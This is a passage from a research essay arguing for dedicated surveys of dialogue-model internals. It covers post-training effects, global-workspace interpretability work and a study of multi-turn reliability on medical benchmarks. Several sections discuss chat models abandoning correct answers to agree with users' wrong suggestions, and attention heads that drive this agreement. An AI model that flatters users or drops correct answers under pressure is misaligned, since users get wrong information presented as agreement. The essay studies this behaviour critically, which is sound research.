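Post-trained models differ from base models in how confident their predictions are, and the cause is still unknown. Du and colleagues tested whether the cause is "entropy neurons", which adjust a model's confidence without changing the order of its predictions. These neurons were largely the same before and after post-training, so something else must cause the difference. The researchers did not study instruction-following, because they found it hard to define and to test in a base model. They also used single statements and requests, so they did not test how post-training changes turn-taking.

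### Representations that a model can put into words

The methods above require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) instead look for anything a model is in a position to say. The work comes from Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes the main tool, the Jacobian lens, as a measure of how much an internal activation affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts. Activations that tend to make the model say a certain word or concept belong to what the researchers call the J-space.

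Global workspace theory, a theory of conscious access in people, holds that the brain does most of its processing automatically but makes a small part available for report, planning and reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts an image or plan that a person can describe with the automatic adjustment of their posture. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), places the model's reportable representations in a band of intermediate layers. Dehaene and Naccache discussed the Anthropic study with one of its researchers while it was still changing, partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is not a fully independent check.

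Unlike a probe, the lens selects representations by their effect on the output, so it should not pick out information that the model never uses. But because it averages over contexts, it can miss some effects. If an activation makes "penguin" more likely in half of the contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though it affects the output in every context.

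Lu and colleagues report that Lindsey, another of the study's researchers, had earlier inserted patterns of activation into models and observed that the models could describe the content of those patterns. This is evidence that some reports depend on the model's internal state. But a model could name a concept correctly and still give the wrong reason for its answer, because the processing that led to the answer may lie outside the part it can report.

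## Why do dialogue models need surveys of their own, and what should these record?

Rogers and colleagues gathered the scattered studies of BERT and compared their findings. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have done the same for studies of the internals of dialogue models. The main surveys of linguistic knowledge exclude these models or mix them with base models, and other surveys that include them are organised around different questions.

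### What the existing surveys leave out

López-Otal and colleagues exclude models adapted as conversational agents, such as ChatGPT. They wanted to know what pre-training alone teaches a model about language, and they consider these models modified, much like models fine-tuned for a task. The exclusion makes sense for their question, but the 160 papers they reviewed reveal little about assistants.

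Chang and Bergen consider models without fine-tuning "unless otherwise specified", but they include some early instruction-following models. OpenAI offered several versions of GPT-3, some already trained to follow instructions. Chang and Bergen say in a footnote that a result for GPT-3 may come from one of these versions, and they promise a specific note only for models trained with reinforcement learning.

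Graichen and colleagues record each model's fine-tuning status and do not list fine-tuning as a reason to exclude a study. Their database can therefore include chat models, but the regression they use to compare accuracy scores has no term that separates chat models from base models.

Surveys about conversation mostly cover what models can do. *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) reviews evaluations, abilities and training methods, and *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) sorts similar work by task. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) is probably the nearest thing to a survey of an assistant's internals. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. It reviews evidence from behaviour, generalisation and interpretability, but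 only evidence that bears on this hypothesis.

There may also be less research to survey than the number of papers on chat models suggests. *Many Are My Names* (2026) describes research on how models represent personas internally as limited. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) similarly describes individual studies of trait directions as covering a narrow range of traits, whereas its own list has 53.

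### Why results on base models may not carry over

Post-training changes a model's internals, and the amount of change seems to depend on the kind of training. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared base models with versions trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) or by reinforcement learning. It used crosscoders, networks that identify features in two models at once, and gave each feature a score from 0 (found only in the base model) to 1 (found only in the trained one). Supervised fine-tuning produced many features above 0.8 and left some near 0, so the model had gained some features and lost others. Reinforcement learning produced far fewer new features and kept most of the base model's features.

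This result calls for some caution, because the features come from a separately trained network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists instability between random starting points among the known problems of sparse autoencoders, close relatives of crosscoders. But a second study, using a different measure, also found that the training stage matters. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) followed Llama 3.1 8B through the three stages of the Tülu 3.1 recipe: supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check. Each stage changed the arrangement of the model's vectors differently. Reinforcement learning also narrowed the range of solutions the model tried on competition mathematics problems.

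Chats also differ from ordinary text because software marks each turn as the system's instructions, the user's message or the assistant's reply. *What would it mean if assistants are privileged* points out that text generated in the assistant's turn will most likely have the assistant's character. BERT's input has a vector that marks the first or second text, but nothing that marks the speaker. A probe that works on the user's words may fail on the same words in a reply, and an experiment on a base model cannot reveal this.

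Researchers can test what a model has learned about these roles by changing the marker. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026), the model writes the next *user* message after an answer. A message that responds sensibly to the answer is evidence that the model has learned how a user might react. The paper uses both the model's own answers and answers from elsewhere to see whether the source matters.

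Dialogue models also represent their own character and the user. Chen and colleagues found a model of the user in LLaMa2Chat-13B. Other chatbots seem to have one too, since *What Kind of User Are You?*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues, reports similar linear directions in several open chatbots. Other findings differ between models. *Many Are My Names* found that Gemma entered one persona-related internal mode immediately, while Llama drifted into it over several turns. A study of only the first turn would have missed the change in Llama.

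### Reliability over several turns

Long conversations may also change how well a model uses what it knows. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested this with multiple-choice questions from three medical benchmarks. They first gave 17 models all the options at once. In a second version, a model chose between the right answer and one wrong option, then had to decide at each later turn whether to keep its answer or switch to a new wrong one. The score after T turns is

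C_T = (1/n) Σᵢ Πₜ [ŷᵢₜ = yᵢ]

where n is the number of questions, yᵢ is the right answer to question i and ŷᵢₜ is the model's choice at turn t. The bracket is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, so a single wrong switch makes the whole product 0.

The researchers report that accuracy and abstention fell by up to 30% on average. These are the averages for accuracy, with a last column recalculated from their results for individual models:

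| Benchmark | All options at once (%) | Over several turns (%) | Change in points | Change without three Qwen 3 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 57.4 | 41.0 | −16.4 | about −8 |
| JAMA clinical cases | 52.5 | 38.9 | −13.5 | about −7 |
| MedMCQA | 59.3 | 42.0 | −17.3 | about −10 |

The three Qwen 3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, account for about half of the average drop. On the last two benchmarks, whose questions have four options, they scored 54 to 70% when they saw all the options but about 13% over several turns, close to the 12.5% expected from tossing a coin at each of the three turns. They also adopted about half of both the right and the wrong suggestions. This looks more like a problem with the prompt format than like a model giving in to a user, though the published results aren't enough to be sure.

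Most of the other models also got worse, so the effect is probably real but smaller than the averages suggest. GPT-5.2 lost only 0.8 to 2.5 points. Some of the loss may be unrelated to conversation, because a model that makes the right choice 90% of the time will make three right choices in a row only 73% of the time. A useful control would present the same pairs of options in separate conversations.

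The abstention results are harder to use. In this test the right answer was missing, and the model had to keep choosing "None of the Above". Guo and colleagues report average drops of 32 to 37 points, but for every model and benchmark, their abstention scores with all options present are identical to the accuracy scores. They also describe some large models' abstention in that setting as near or below chance, while their table lists scores above 55%. They therefore appear to have used the wrong baseline, and the size of the drop is unknown.

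A third test measured what models did after correctly choosing "None of the Above" once. On average, they then accepted 66 to 71% of the right answers they were offered and 36 to 48% of the wrong ones. Guo and colleagues say most models tend towards "blind switching". That fairly describes the three Qwen 3 models but is too strong for the average. GPT-5.2 accepted 89 to 93% of the right answers and 4 to 21% of the wrong ones.

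These results don't show what happened inside the models. A model that switches might no longer represent its first answer as correct, or it might still do so and agree with the user anyway. Guo and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences is responsible, but they tested only instruction-trained versions, so they cannot compare the models before and after preference training. Researchers could separate these explanations by probing for the right answer at every turn, intervening on what they find, and repeating the test at each training stage. Guo and colleagues suggest a simpler first step, which is to track the probabilities the model gives its answers.

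### The case against a separate survey

One objection to separate surveys is that the base model still underlies the assistant, as Chang and Bergen point out. Du and colleagues found that post-training barely changed where models store facts or how they represent truth, and reinforcement learning seems to leave most features in place. If Marks and colleagues are right, even the assistant's character comes largely from pre-training. For a topic such as subject–verb agreement, a few spot checks on assistants would probably be enough, without repeating all the BERT studies. But the base model's refusal direction had little effect on the Instruct model, so the objection is stronger for grammar and facts than for conduct.

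General surveys of interpretability already include chat models. One by Zhang and colleagues covers over 200 papers and has a section on personas and roles. It describes, for example, a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that about 4% of a model's attention heads produced much of its tendency to agree with users. Retraining only those heads reduced the tendency and did less harm to reasoning than ordinary fine-tuning.

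The survey helps readers find relevant papers but is less useful for comparing such findings. Its table lists the part of the model studied, the methods, the venue and the year, but not the model, its version, its training stage or the conversational turn. Readers therefore have to open each paper to learn whether two results concern comparable models. Zhang and colleagues also propose a minimal set of tests for interventions, covering mathematics, safety and factual knowledge, but none of these is specifically about conversation.

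Access is a harder problem, because researchers need a model's activations to study its internals and many leading models are closed. Lu and colleagues, for example, could study only open ones. Developers also replace their models quickly and sometimes update them after release, whereas BERT's weights stayed unchanged and available. A result about a dialogue model may therefore describe a version that nobody can use any more.

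A survey can't solve this, but it can separate results for open and closed models and record the date of each result. It could also encourage researchers to concentrate on a few open models with every training stage available, as the Tülu study did. A narrative survey would go out of date quickly, so a shared database seems better. Graichen and colleagues already have one, with a form for other researchers to add papers, and extending it may be easier than building a new one.

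### What to record

Graichen and colleagues recommend reporting complete data, including a model's architecture, size, tokenizer and training data, every category of a benchmark, and the wording of prompts. They also recommend agreeing on definitions, which differ between teams. They define 11 types of syntactic phenomenon, while another team classes negation as reasoning and words such as "ever" as semantics.

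Definitions are at least as unsettled for dialogue models. In the section by Zhang and colleagues, "persona" covers personality traits such as extraversion, professions such as chemist, and the kind of person the model takes the user to be. A count of studies that "found persona representations" would combine all three. The database should therefore have separate entries for the assistant's usual character, a role it has been told to play, and its picture of the user. It should also keep each paper's own term alongside the shared one.

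The 32 items that Graichen and colleagues record are a good basis for the rest. For studies of internal mechanisms, they include whether the researchers intervened, whether they studied the model during or after training, and whether they examined single neurons or whole layers. Dialogue models need some further items:

- The exact version, and the last training stage it went through. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) complains that studies of internals usually take a finished model and do not relate their findings to the way it was trained.
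- The system prompt, even if there was none.
- The turn, and whose words the researchers measured. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency*, track six trait directions through a conversation because a chatbot's behaviour can shift from turn to turn. A single average would hide this.
- The baseline, such as a classifier that sees only the words (for a probe) or a random push (for steering).
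- Side effects of any intervention. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which steering a model towards joy made it less careful about privacy.

Each record in a survey should describe one result, because a paper may test many models and find different things in each. The survey should include failures, to reduce the bias towards published successes. Where annotators have to use judgement, such as when deciding which kind of persona a paper means, two people should code the same papers and report how often they agree.

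### A sample record

This illustration uses one result from Guo and colleagues.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Phenomenon, shared term | Keeping a correct answer when the user suggests wrong ones |
| Phenomenon, paper's term | Positive conviction |
| Model and version | GPT-4o, snapshot of 6 August 2024 (closed) |
| Training stage | Finished assistant; no earlier stage tested |
| System prompt | Not stated |
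| Prompting | Worked examples first, direct answers, temperature 1.0 |
| Turn and speaker | The assistant's choices, from the first turn until no wrong options remain |
| Material | 400 questions based on clinical cases from JAMA journals |
| Kind of evidence | Outputs only |
| Baseline | 69.2% correct with all options at once; no test of the same pairs in separate conversations |
| Result | 52.5% correct at the end |
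| Uncertainty | Not stated; roughly ±5 points for a sample of 400 |
| Intervention on internals | None |

GPT-4o is one of the easier models to record, because the researchers give a dated snapshot. For GPT-5.2 they give only the month in which they used it. They call the 70-billion-parameter Llama model they tested Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 in different places, though these are separate releases, so an annotator would have to ask them which one they used.
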